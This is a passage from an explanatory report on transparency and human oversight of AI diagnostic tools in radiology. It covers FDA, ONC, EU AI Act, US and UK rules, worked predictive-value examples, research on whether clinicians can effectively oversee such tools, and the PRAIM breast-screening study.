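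### The FDA's four items for decision support

The FDA's most detailed advice on informing clinicians concerns decision support that is not a medical device. So that professionals can review the basis of its recommendations independently, as the fourth criterion requires, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

1. The software's purpose, its intended professional users and its intended patients. A hospital needs this to decide in which departments to switch it on.
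2. The medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. This shows whether local records are good enough. If a hospital records smoking history only in free text, software that expects a coded entry may find nothing.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the study results. With this, a hospital can judge whether the results are likely to hold for its own patients.
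4. Relevant facts about the individual patient, together with what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The clinician uses this to decide how far to rely on one particular recommendation.

The third item should also help users judge whether the developer followed good practice, for example by using independent datasets for development and validation. If the same patients appear in both datasets, the developer has partly tested the software on cases it learned from, and the results will look too good.

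One of the guidance's examples illustrates the fourth item. The software suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, based on their age and daily step counts. It shows a patient's average steps beside those of people of similar age and disease severity. It also flags limitations, such as days without step data or large swings from day to day. Suppose a patient's average has fallen sharply but 12 of the last 30 days have no data. Before ordering a chest scan, the doctor can ask whether the patient simply left the step counter at home.

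The FDA also warns against information overload in its guidance. Complete information is not enough to satisfy the recommendation, because a clinician may never find the one relevant warning in a long document. Some developers may need usability tests to check whether their presentation works, according to the FDA, and a hospital can ask for the results.

### Labelling for AI devices

For tools that analyse images, binding US labelling rules depend on the type of device. For software that characterises lesions suspicious of cancer, federal regulation requires the labelling to describe the patient population, how the images are meant to be read, the users and their training, the inputs and outputs, and the compatible imaging equipment. The labelling must also list situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality or certain subpopulations, and summarise the performance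 tests, including analyses by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. A US hospital that buys such a tool can therefore already insist on much of what Article 13 will require in Europe from 2028.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed broader advice in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that labelling for any AI device state that the device uses AI, explain its role in the workflow, describe the development and test data, and give performance figures and known limitations. It suggests a "model card", a short standard summary, as one possible format. The FDA listed a final version among its priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Such guidance is not binding even when final, so a hospital that wants a model card should ask for one in the contract.

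In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA also published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They are not binding either, but they cover when information should be given and to whom, which most lists of what it should contain neglect. A purchasing committee needs the study results before it signs a contract, and the radiologist needs an on-screen warning when an image is unsuitable for the tool. Both need to be told about any update that changes performance. In Great Britain, these principles are the closest counterpart to Article 13. NHS hospitals in England should also ask for the manufacturer's safety case under DCB0129.

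### The end of the "source attributes" rule

Many US hospitals also use predictive software inside their electronic patient records, such as a score that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for record software. Since January 2025, certified products that offer predictive tools have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses for which the tool is unsuitable and whether it relies on demographic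 or social data.

The duty covers any predictive tool a developer supplies as part of the certified product, even if another company made the tool, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains. It generally does not cover a mammography tool that a radiology department buys separately and runs in its own imaging system.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Less than two years later, ONC removed both the source attributes requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools in its HTI-5 final rule of 26 October 2026. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it dropped 14.

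The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Until then, hospitals can open the source attributes for the tools they use, and they should save copies.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a good answer to ONC's first argument, because a committee may need to read a validation summary only once, before purchase, so how often doctors open it at the bedside is a poor measure of its value. The cost argument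 is hard to assess because the $1.55 billion saving given in Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, is for the whole rule.

The FDA is only a partial substitute, because many decision support tools inside patient records fall outside its device review. The sepsis score is an exception, because the FDA's guidance treats software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alarm as a device. A hospital can therefore ask the supplier of such an alarm for its clearance letter. For other predictive tools, Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update.

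### From the study's patients to the hospital's

Even complete and correct figures can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study. Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, often differs most. Researchers commonly add diseased cases to a study because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity well.

Take an invented tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The manufacturer states a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, from a study of 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which showed a collapsed lung. Prevalence in the study was therefore 20%. In the hospital that is considering the tool, it is 1%. The hospital wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged X-rays that really show the disease:

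PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the hospital's prevalence, the calculation is:

PPV = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The table gives the same result in counts, for the study and for 10,000 of the hospital's X-rays.

| | Study: 1,000 X-rays | Hospital: 10,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 200 | 100 |
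| Collapsed lungs that the tool flags | 180 | 90 |
| False flags | 40 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 220, or 82% | 90 of 585, or 15% |
| Collapsed lungs among unflagged X-rays | 20 of 780, or 1 in 39 | 10 of 9,415, or about 1 in 940 |

The software performs identically in both columns, yet four in five flags are correct in the study and fewer than one in six at the hospital. A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would get about 12 flags a day, about 2 of them correct. The department can use these numbers to decide whether staff have time to respond to each flag, and can warn them in advance that most will be false.

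The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the hospital, which is often optimistic. Studies may include clear-cut cases of disease and unusually clean images from healthy people, while hospital patients have old scars, tubes and several illnesses at once. If specificity fell from 95% to 90%, false flags would double to 990 and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. A hospital should therefore also run the formula with several values lower than those advertised.

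If the information supplied with a tool omits subgroup figures, the overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in some patients. Suppose that 160 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the study were on X-rays of patients standing in the radiology department, and 40 were on portable X-rays of patients lying in bed. The tool found 152 of the 160 and 28 of the 40. Its overall sensitivity was the advertised 90% (180 of 200), but its sensitivity was 95% for standing patients and only 70% for those in bed. An intensive care unit, where nearly all patients are in bed, would miss about 30 of every 100 collapsed lungs if it relied on the tool, compared with the 10 that the overall figure suggests.

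The same arithmetic applies to groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or make of scanner. Hospitals should ask for the counts as well as the percentages, because small groups give uncertain results. If a tool detects 28 of 40 cases among patients in bed, its true sensitivity for those patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. If the supplier has no figure for a group, the overall average is a poor guess at how the tool performs in that group.

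### What manufacturers disclose in practice

Audits have found large gaps in the public documents about AI devices. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, a 2025 article in npj Digital Medicine, scored the FDA's public summaries for 1,012 devices from 0 to 17 by how many facts they gave about the model and its testing. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance metric. Scores had improved by less than one point since the FDA and its partners issued guidelines on good machine learning practice in 2021.

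Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Among those 505 devices, 29% had results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. A hospital therefore could not use the public documents to do the subgroup calculation above for most of these tools. The two audits drew on largely the same list of devices, so they do not independently confirm each other.

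*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) assessed the public documentation of 14 radiology products with EU certification. Transparency scores ranged from 6% to 61% of the possible points, with a median of 29%, and information about training data was among the main gaps. The sample is small and the researchers designed the scoring questionnaire themselves, so the ranking matters less than the finding that even the best product missed more than a third of the points.

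Users are more likely to find published research on a tool. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 certified products on the European market, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. However, a study may cover an older version of the tool or measure only its technical accuracy.

These audits covered public documents, and the instructions that customers receive may contain more. Manufacturers may have measured the missing figures, so the low scores are a reason to request them. The gaps in public documents still do harm, because a hospital cannot compare products properly until it starts negotiating with each supplier.

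### Trade secrets and length

Suppliers object that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets. This is a fair objection to disclosing source code, the model's internal parameters and the exact way they selected and labelled training images, which may have cost a great deal to develop, but a hospital can judge a tool without them. The number of cancers that a tool missed in women under 50 may help a competitor sell its own tool, but does not help it build a better one. Article 13 contains no exemption for trade secrets, and the FDA recommends an adequate plain-language explanation whether or not the software is proprietary. For other sensitive details, such as the names of the hospitals that supplied test images, a confidentiality agreement is usually enough, but it must leave the hospital free to warn its staff and report failures to regulators.

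Suppliers also complain about the work involved. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reported in December 2024 that developers of record software had long been concerned about the scope of the AI transparency rules and the short deadlines. When ONC issued the final HTI-5 rule, the EHR Association (2026), which represents these developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations. Answering a different questionnaire from every hospital is a real burden for a small company, and hospitals could reduce it by agreeing on a common form.

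The information that comes with a tool should be split into several documents, because a committee and a radiologist have different questions. The committee needs the full study results and the subgroup tables. Radiologists need one page on what the tool detects, where it tends to fail and what a blank result means, since few of them will read an 80-page manual between examinations. Warnings about an individual image belong on the screen.

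### Checklist and grounds for refusal

Before buying a tool or accepting a major update, the hospital should be able to tick off each of these points:

- The intended purpose covers the hospital's patients, users, scanners and way of reading.
- The certificate or clearance, the instructions and the study results all refer to the version on offer.
- The supplier has stated sensitivity and specificity, with counts, at the threshold the hospital will use.
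- The test cases were separate from the training cases, and the supplier has explained which cases it excluded and how it established who really had the disease.
- Results are available for the groups and equipment that matter locally, or the supplier has admitted in writing that it has none.
- The hospital has calculated the positive predictive value and the expected number of flags per day at its own prevalence.
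- Staff know how the tool behaves when an image is missing, incomplete or of poor quality. A failed analysis must not look like a blank result.
- The instructions describe the oversight measures, and the department has the staff to carry them out.
- The contract gives the hospital access to logs, advance notice of updates, and revised performance figures when the model changes.

A hospital should not buy a tool if the planned use falls outside the tool's intended purpose, or if the supplier cannot show a legally required certificate or clearance. It should also refuse if the supplier will not disclose the tool's error rates even under a confidentiality agreement, or if users cannot tell a failed analysis from a negative result. A contract that forbids the hospital to test the tool or report its failures is another good reason to refuse.

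The hospital can handle other gaps by limiting the tool's use or testing it first. If the only missing figure is for children, the hospital can restrict the tool to adults, as long as it can stop children's images from reaching the software. If there are no results for the make of scanner the hospital uses, it can run the tool on past images with known diagnoses before any clinician sees its output. The purchasing file should record which figure was missing, who accepted the gap and what the hospital did about it.

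## Assigning people to oversee the tool

Once a hospital has bought a tool and read its instructions, it has to decide who will oversee it. Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has a realistic chance of noticing a wrong output and the power to change what happens to the patient, and a signature is not evidence of either.

A manager can check whether a department has real oversight by taking a recent mistake by the tool and asking how anyone would have noticed it. The answer should describe what people do, rather than just say that a radiologist signs every report. For example, the radiologist searches all the images before looking at the tool's marks, has enough time to do so, and can recall the patient without asking permission.

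Records of disagreement also help, if the department knows how much disagreement to expect. In the invented screening example, 99 of 107 flags are false, so a radiologist who agrees with every flag is not judging them. Blank results are harder to assess. The tool misses 2 cancers in 893 blank results, so even a careful radiologist may find no missed cancers in several hundred of them. In 5,000 blank results, the tool would miss about 11 cancers. If the radiologist has found none of them, either the cancers were invisible on the images or the radiologist has stopped searching, and a colleague should review the images to find out which.

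### Article 14(4) in a radiology department

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five things the tool, as supplied, must enable overseers to do. The 2026 amendments did not change this list.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. For example, a radiologist should know before the first session that the tool gives lower scores to images from one of the department's X-ray machines. To monitor the tool, someone also has to see the totals. If it normally flags 107 mammograms in 1,000 but flags only 60 in the first 1,000 after an update, that person should find out why.

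Point (b) concerns staying aware of automation bias. A department can show its radiologists cancers that the tool missed, and require them to search the whole image whenever the tool flags nothing. The wording is weak, because a provider could argue that a warning on the login screen keeps users aware. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also find the point oddly specific, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can do the same damage. They add that a good tool makes this problem worse, because it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is usually right.

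Point (c) covers correct interpretation of the output. The radiologist has to know that a blank result means a score below the threshold, and that an examination score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input, which can matter just as much. A standard screening mammogram has four images. If one fails to transfer and the tool analyses only three, a radiologist who understands the score will still misread it unless the screen shows which images the tool received.

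Point (d) covers the power not to use the tool in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a radiologist might recall a woman despite a blank result, delete a sentence from a draft report, or move a head scan up the queue by hand. Each of these should take seconds. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone even when they doubt it. A one-click reason code gives the department a record with much less work for the radiologist.

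Finally, point (e) requires a way to intervene or to stop the system so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state". Few radiology tools have a physical stop button. Staff usually stop one by switching off its connection to the imaging system, and someone on every shift needs to know how. In a safe state, radiologists continue reading scans without the tool, which is possible only if the department still has enough of them. A hospital that has cut its reading staff because of the software may therefore be unable to stop it safely.

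All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. That flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both mammography and recruitment software, but it leaves providers and hospitals unsure what is enough. Technical standards should eventually help, although, as Sterz and colleagues point out, following one creates only a presumption of compliance, and a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. The Act specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and not for cancer scans. Article 14(5) generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

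### What the manufacturer designs and what the hospital assigns

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could design the software to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. As a deployer measure, the hospital could require a second radiologist to read every case in which the first disagrees with the tool. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a May 2026 note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the manufacturer's share as interfaces that let users override the output and instructions that let them interpret it.

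Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as deployer. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions (Article 26(1)). They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support (Article 26(2)). The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support, so the table gives a practical reading of each.

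| | What the hospital should be able to show | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The overseer can read this type of image without the tool | A junior emergency doctor relies on a fracture tool because nobody has taught them to read wrist X-rays |
| Training | The overseer has practised with the current version, including on cases it gets wrong | Staff trained before an update changed the threshold |
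| Authority | The overseer can reject a result alone, and someone on each shift can switch the tool off | A radiologist who spots a fault on Friday night has to wait for a manager on Monday |
| Support | The rota includes time for oversight, and technical help is available | The hospital adds the role to a full clinical workload |

The junior doctor in the table is the most awkward case, because hospitals often buy a fracture tool to help doctors who are not expert at reading X-rays. The doctor can use the tool but is a poor choice as its only overseer. A radiologist with authority to call patients back could review the X-rays the next morning, but the hospital would have to accept that nobody competent was checking the tool overnight.

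Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Hospitals need some freedom, since a small clinic and a university hospital cannot use the same rota, but as a result the Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. The only external standard is the instructions for use. If they require a full independent reading of every image, Article 26(1) obliges the hospital to carry it out. If they merely recommend "appropriate clinical judgement", the hospital sets its own standard. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because it makes the product look cheaper to run.

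It is sensible to name at least two people to oversee each tool. The radiologist who reads a case oversees the tool's output for that case, and a departmental lead, with a deputy for absences, oversees the tool as a whole. If an outside company reads scans at night, the contract should state who has each role.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (Article 26(7)). It is debatable whether radiologists are "subject to" software that analyses patients' scans. The case that they are is much stronger if the software also records how often each radiologist overrides it.

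These duties start for medical devices in August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation has no human oversight requirement, as Hogan Lovells notes. Until the duties start, an EU hospital that assigns overseers is mostly acting on the manufacturer's instructions, national rules for health professionals and its own judgement.

### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Its softer wording, in force since 27 July 2026, requires organisations to take measures to support AI literacy, but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) classes this as an obligation of means, which a hospital meets by making suitable efforts, whatever the result. A hospital that does nothing still breaches Article 4.

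The European Union explained in the recitals that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. This reasoning is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much less persuasive for a hospital, which already has to train staff and keep records of their competence.

The measures must still take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the organisation uses the system. A one-hour video about chatbots would be a poor fit for radiologists who read mammograms with AI. The duty also covers others who operate the system on the hospital's behalf, such as agency staff. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations.

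The amendment did not change Article 26(2), which from 2028 requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A hospital whose overseer does not understand the tool therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the softer wording of Article 4. In practice, the amendment weakens the requirement for the staff around the overseer, such as the radiographer who takes the images or the surgeon who reads the AI-assisted report. No rule now requires them to reach a particular standard of AI literacy, although they may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

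### The United States: discrimination and review

US federal law has no counterpart to Article 26(2). The closest rule is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), because it binds the hospital that uses a tool rather than the company that makes it. The hospital has an "ongoing duty" to look for tools that use variables such as race or age, and it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it finds.

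The rule covers a wide range of tools. *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, lists flowcharts, calculators and software that is itself a medical device. The American College of Radiology told its members in May 2024 that the rule covers AI-enabled devices (*HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use*).

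An overseer starts by listing the tools that use protected characteristics as inputs. For example, a tool that combines a mammogram with the woman's age to estimate her risk of cancer goes on the list because age is a protected characteristic. The overseer then compares the tool's results across age groups and, if it scores older women too low, tells the radiologists or asks the supplier to correct it. The duty is ongoing, so somebody has to repeat these steps when the hospital adds a tool or a supplier changes the inputs.

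In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out other provisions of the same regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest of the regulation, including section 92.210, remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) may not enforce section 92.210 as strictly as it is written. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unintended differences in outcome between groups) under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. It said that it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The announcement did not mention section 92.210, whose duties to identify and reduce risk do not depend on intent. Still,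 given this position, HHS seems unlikely to pursue a hospital whose tool misses more disease in Black patients if the hospital did not intend the difference.

Even full compliance with Section 92.210 would not amount to human oversight in the European sense. The section protects groups from unequal treatment, so a tool that missed a third of cancers in every group could satisfy it.

Some states require a clinician to review what AI produces, but they differ on what needs review. The Texas duty covers records that AI creates. On a narrow reading, a radiologist could meet it by checking the wording of a draft report without looking at the scan again, but a hospital should not adopt that reading as its own standard. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. It governs insurers'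 use of AI and does not cover how radiology departments read scans. A hospital should therefore check whether its state's law refers to the image, the record or the decision.

### The United Kingdom: who may evaluate an X-ray

The UK radiation regulations are more specific about people and give duties to four roles: the employer, the referrer who requests the examination, the practitioner who justifies it, and the operator who carries out practical parts of it. Clinical evaluation of the image is an operator's task. According to the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*, that operator must be a suitably qualified and trained human, so for chest X-rays a hospital can list an entitled reporting radiographer but not software.

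These rules specify fairly well how competent the overseer must be, but not how closely they must look. A trained operator who accepts an AI result in five seconds has still formally made the evaluation. The employer can partly address this in its written procedures, for instance by requiring the operator to view every image in full and forbidding them to evaluate an X-ray from the AI result alone.

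In England the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services, enforces the radiation regulations. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026), last updated in May, links its existing regulatory work to principles for the good use of AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this CQC's first formal statement on AI. It also quotes CQC's position that it does not "assess or approve specific technologies", so a good inspection result is not an endorsement of the hospital's software.

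HTN (2025), a health technology news site, reports that when CQC assessors inspect general practices, the family doctors' surgeries of the NHS, they look for a responsible clinical safety officer and digital lead with relevant training, and for evidence of human oversight and continuing evaluation. A practice that buys from an NHS procurement list may assume the developer met the appropriate standards, but must still make sure it uses the tool for its intended purpose. Hospitals could reasonably prepare the same evidence.

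### Professional guidance

Professional bodies put the responsibility on the individual doctor. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and expects them to work within their competence. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024 and recommended that doctors be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI recommendation. Radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement that year, which also covers how departments choose, introduce and monitor tools. Medical boards and courts can use these documents when they judge a doctor's conduct, although none of them is a statute.

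British regulators are still discussing what more to tell professionals. In February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees them, held a workshop with regulators and the University of Bristol on ethical guidance for people who use AI in health and social care (Professional Standards Authority, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Under guidance of this kind, a medical council can punish a radiologist who doesn't use independent judgement, but it has no authority over a hospital's rota. The employer, rather than the radiologist, usually decides how many scans are on the list, which software to use and how many colleagues are on duty.

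### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a particular person is in a position to oversee a system. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, if they know about the danger and the action, if they are able to carry it out, and if they want to. This gives four conditions:

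1. Causal power: the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" and gives no such power.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
3. Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Someone who is severely short of sleep, or so bored that their mind inevitably wanders, may fail this condition.
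4. Fitting intentions: the person means to do what the role requires, and competing interests do not pull them away from it.

All four conditions are necessary for effective oversight, and together they are sufficient. The first three are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, a radiologist who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent an error was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if their name is on the report. The researchers caution that legal responsibility is a separate matter.

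The conditions overlap with much of the AI Act. Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) concern knowledge, and points (d) and (e) concern power and self-control. The Act has little that directly matches fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do and not why. It therefore leaves out the pay, targets and workload that affect how a radiologist behaves at the end of a long session.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tries to fill this gap with ideas from work psychology. It argues that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the job motivating and satisfying. One feature of a well-designed job is prompt feedback, which screening lacks. A department can supply some feedback by sending readers the later diagnoses of women whose mammograms they read.

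### Twenty seconds per case

Suppose a radiologist has a target of 180 screening mammograms an hour and an average of 20 seconds for each, which leaves no spare time. As in the earlier example, the tool flags 107 examinations in 1,000.

The radiologist has fairly strong causal power, because they can recall any woman and ignore any score. That power shrinks if using it is slow. A 60-second form for each override would take as much time as three other examinations.

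The arrangement fails on epistemic access. At 20 seconds per examination, the radiologist has five seconds for each of the four images and no time to compare them with earlier mammograms. If each of the 107 flagged cases takes a minute, they use 6,420 of the 20,000 seconds available for 1,000 examinations, which leaves about 15 seconds for each of the other 893. The cancers that the tool missed are all among those 893, so a radiologist who examines the flagged cases carefully has even less time to find them.

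Self-control is harder to judge. Nothing physically prevents the radiologist from slowing down, and Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that are merely unattractive from those that are not real. The radiologist probably has self-control in the first half hour, but exhaustion may have weakened it considerably after three hours and 540 examinations.

The target also creates a conflict of intentions. The radiologist surely wants to find cancers, but the hospital measures how many reports they complete. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where one person is supposed to both watch a system for unfairness and use it to pick the best candidates. The radiologist is likewise supposed to evaluate the tool critically while using it to get through the list.

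All four conditions are necessary, so failing the knowledge condition alone makes this oversight ineffective for blank results. More training would not fix this, because the radiologist may know exactly how the tool fails and still lack the time to look for cancers it missed. The hospital could lengthen the reading time, shorten the sessions or add a second reader. If it does none of these, it should stop describing the radiologist as a safeguard against those cancers.

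Experienced radiologists take in a great deal at a glance, and 20 seconds may be enough for an X-ray of a finger. The conditions allow for this, because what counts as sufficient knowledge depends on the task. A department should therefore measure how long its own radiologists need for a full reading without the tool, and treat a target time far below that as a warning.

Some experimental evidence links real choice to responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised a simulated drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The experiment recorded how people felt in an unfamiliar task and did not test radiologists, but it suggests that a hospital should not expect overseers to feel answerable for the result if it gives them no real choice.

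### Ben Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan who studies algorithms in government, rejects the assumption behind most of these rules, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for human discretion or restrict fully automated decisions. He argues that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them, since they follow wrong outputs, reject correct ones, and do not reliably improve with training or explanations. Requiring oversight then makes matters worse, he says, because it gives an institution permission to use a flawed tool and lets it answer any criticism of the software by saying that a human makes the final decision.

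Diagnostic AI seems especially open to this objection. Hospitals often buy a tool because it may detect things that radiologists miss, and then rely on those same radiologists to catch its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues call this ironic and say it is typical in medical diagnostics.

They reply that Green's evidence does not justify giving up on human oversight. Studies have also found people who caught errors by automated systems, and researchers now know more about what helps. If people fail when they lack time, information and real power, the sensible response is to demand that they get them. Abolishing the duty while keeping the tools would leave patients with a flawed product and nobody responsible for questioning it.

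This reply is a convincing argument against removing the human, but Green does not simply propose that. He wants institutions to show, before they adopt a tool, that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. That condition is stricter than anything in Article 26, which requires a hospital to assign competent people but not to test whether they catch the tool's errors. The two sides are closer than they look, and their remaining disagreement is about evidence. If radiologists with enough time and good training still missed most of the tool's errors, adding more conditions would not make the mandate work, and the hospital would have to limit or refuse the tool.

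A hospital can apply Green's test without waiting for legislators. Before the tool goes live, the hospital can have its own radiologists review past cases at their normal pace, including some the tool is known to have got wrong, and count how many of the tool's errors they correct. If they correct 4 out of 20, the hospital should not record "radiologist review" as the control for that hazard in its safety file.

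## Dividing the reading between clinician and AI

How a hospital divides the reading between radiologists and software determines what the radiologist sees and when, and therefore how many of the software's errors the radiologist can correct. The best evidence comes from European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If either suspects cancer, two or more radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The main trials compared AI with this double reading.

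### AI shown during the reading

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist reads the images with the tool's marks and scores on the screen and makes a single decision. MammoScreen 5 works this way. The radiologist can check a mark fairly easily, but can catch a cancer the tool missed only by searching the images in full.

Reading with an AI tool adds little time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases. With the tool, sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, while average reading time rose from 146 to 149 seconds. Those readers averaged over two minutes per case, so the result may not hold for a radiologist who has 20 seconds.

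This arrangement also suits departments where only one person reads each image. Its main weakness is that nobody records what the radiologist thought before seeing the tool's output. If the radiologist and the tool agree on 98% of cases, the department cannot tell how often the radiologist reached the same conclusion independently.

### AI shown after a first opinion

Alternatively, the radiologist reads the images unaided and records an opinion before the software shows its result, and can then keep or change that opinion. Someone the software has not yet influenced therefore looks at least once at every cancer it misses, and the log shows who changed their mind and in which direction. However, the images need a second look whenever the radiologist and the software disagree. Some radiologists may also rush the first reading because they expect the software to warn them if they miss something.

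In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a partial version of this arrangement in Germany. The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites and used software from Vara, whose staff were among the researchers. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look again. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 examinations and accepted it for 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

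The software gave its reassuring results much earlier, tagging 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the tagged images were probably easier.

The tags may also have made radiologists less watchful. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, radiologists whose viewers did not display the AI results found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, or about one in 4,300. The difference is only a hint, because the numbers are small and unadjusted and the groups were not randomised.

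Two radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with similar recall rates.

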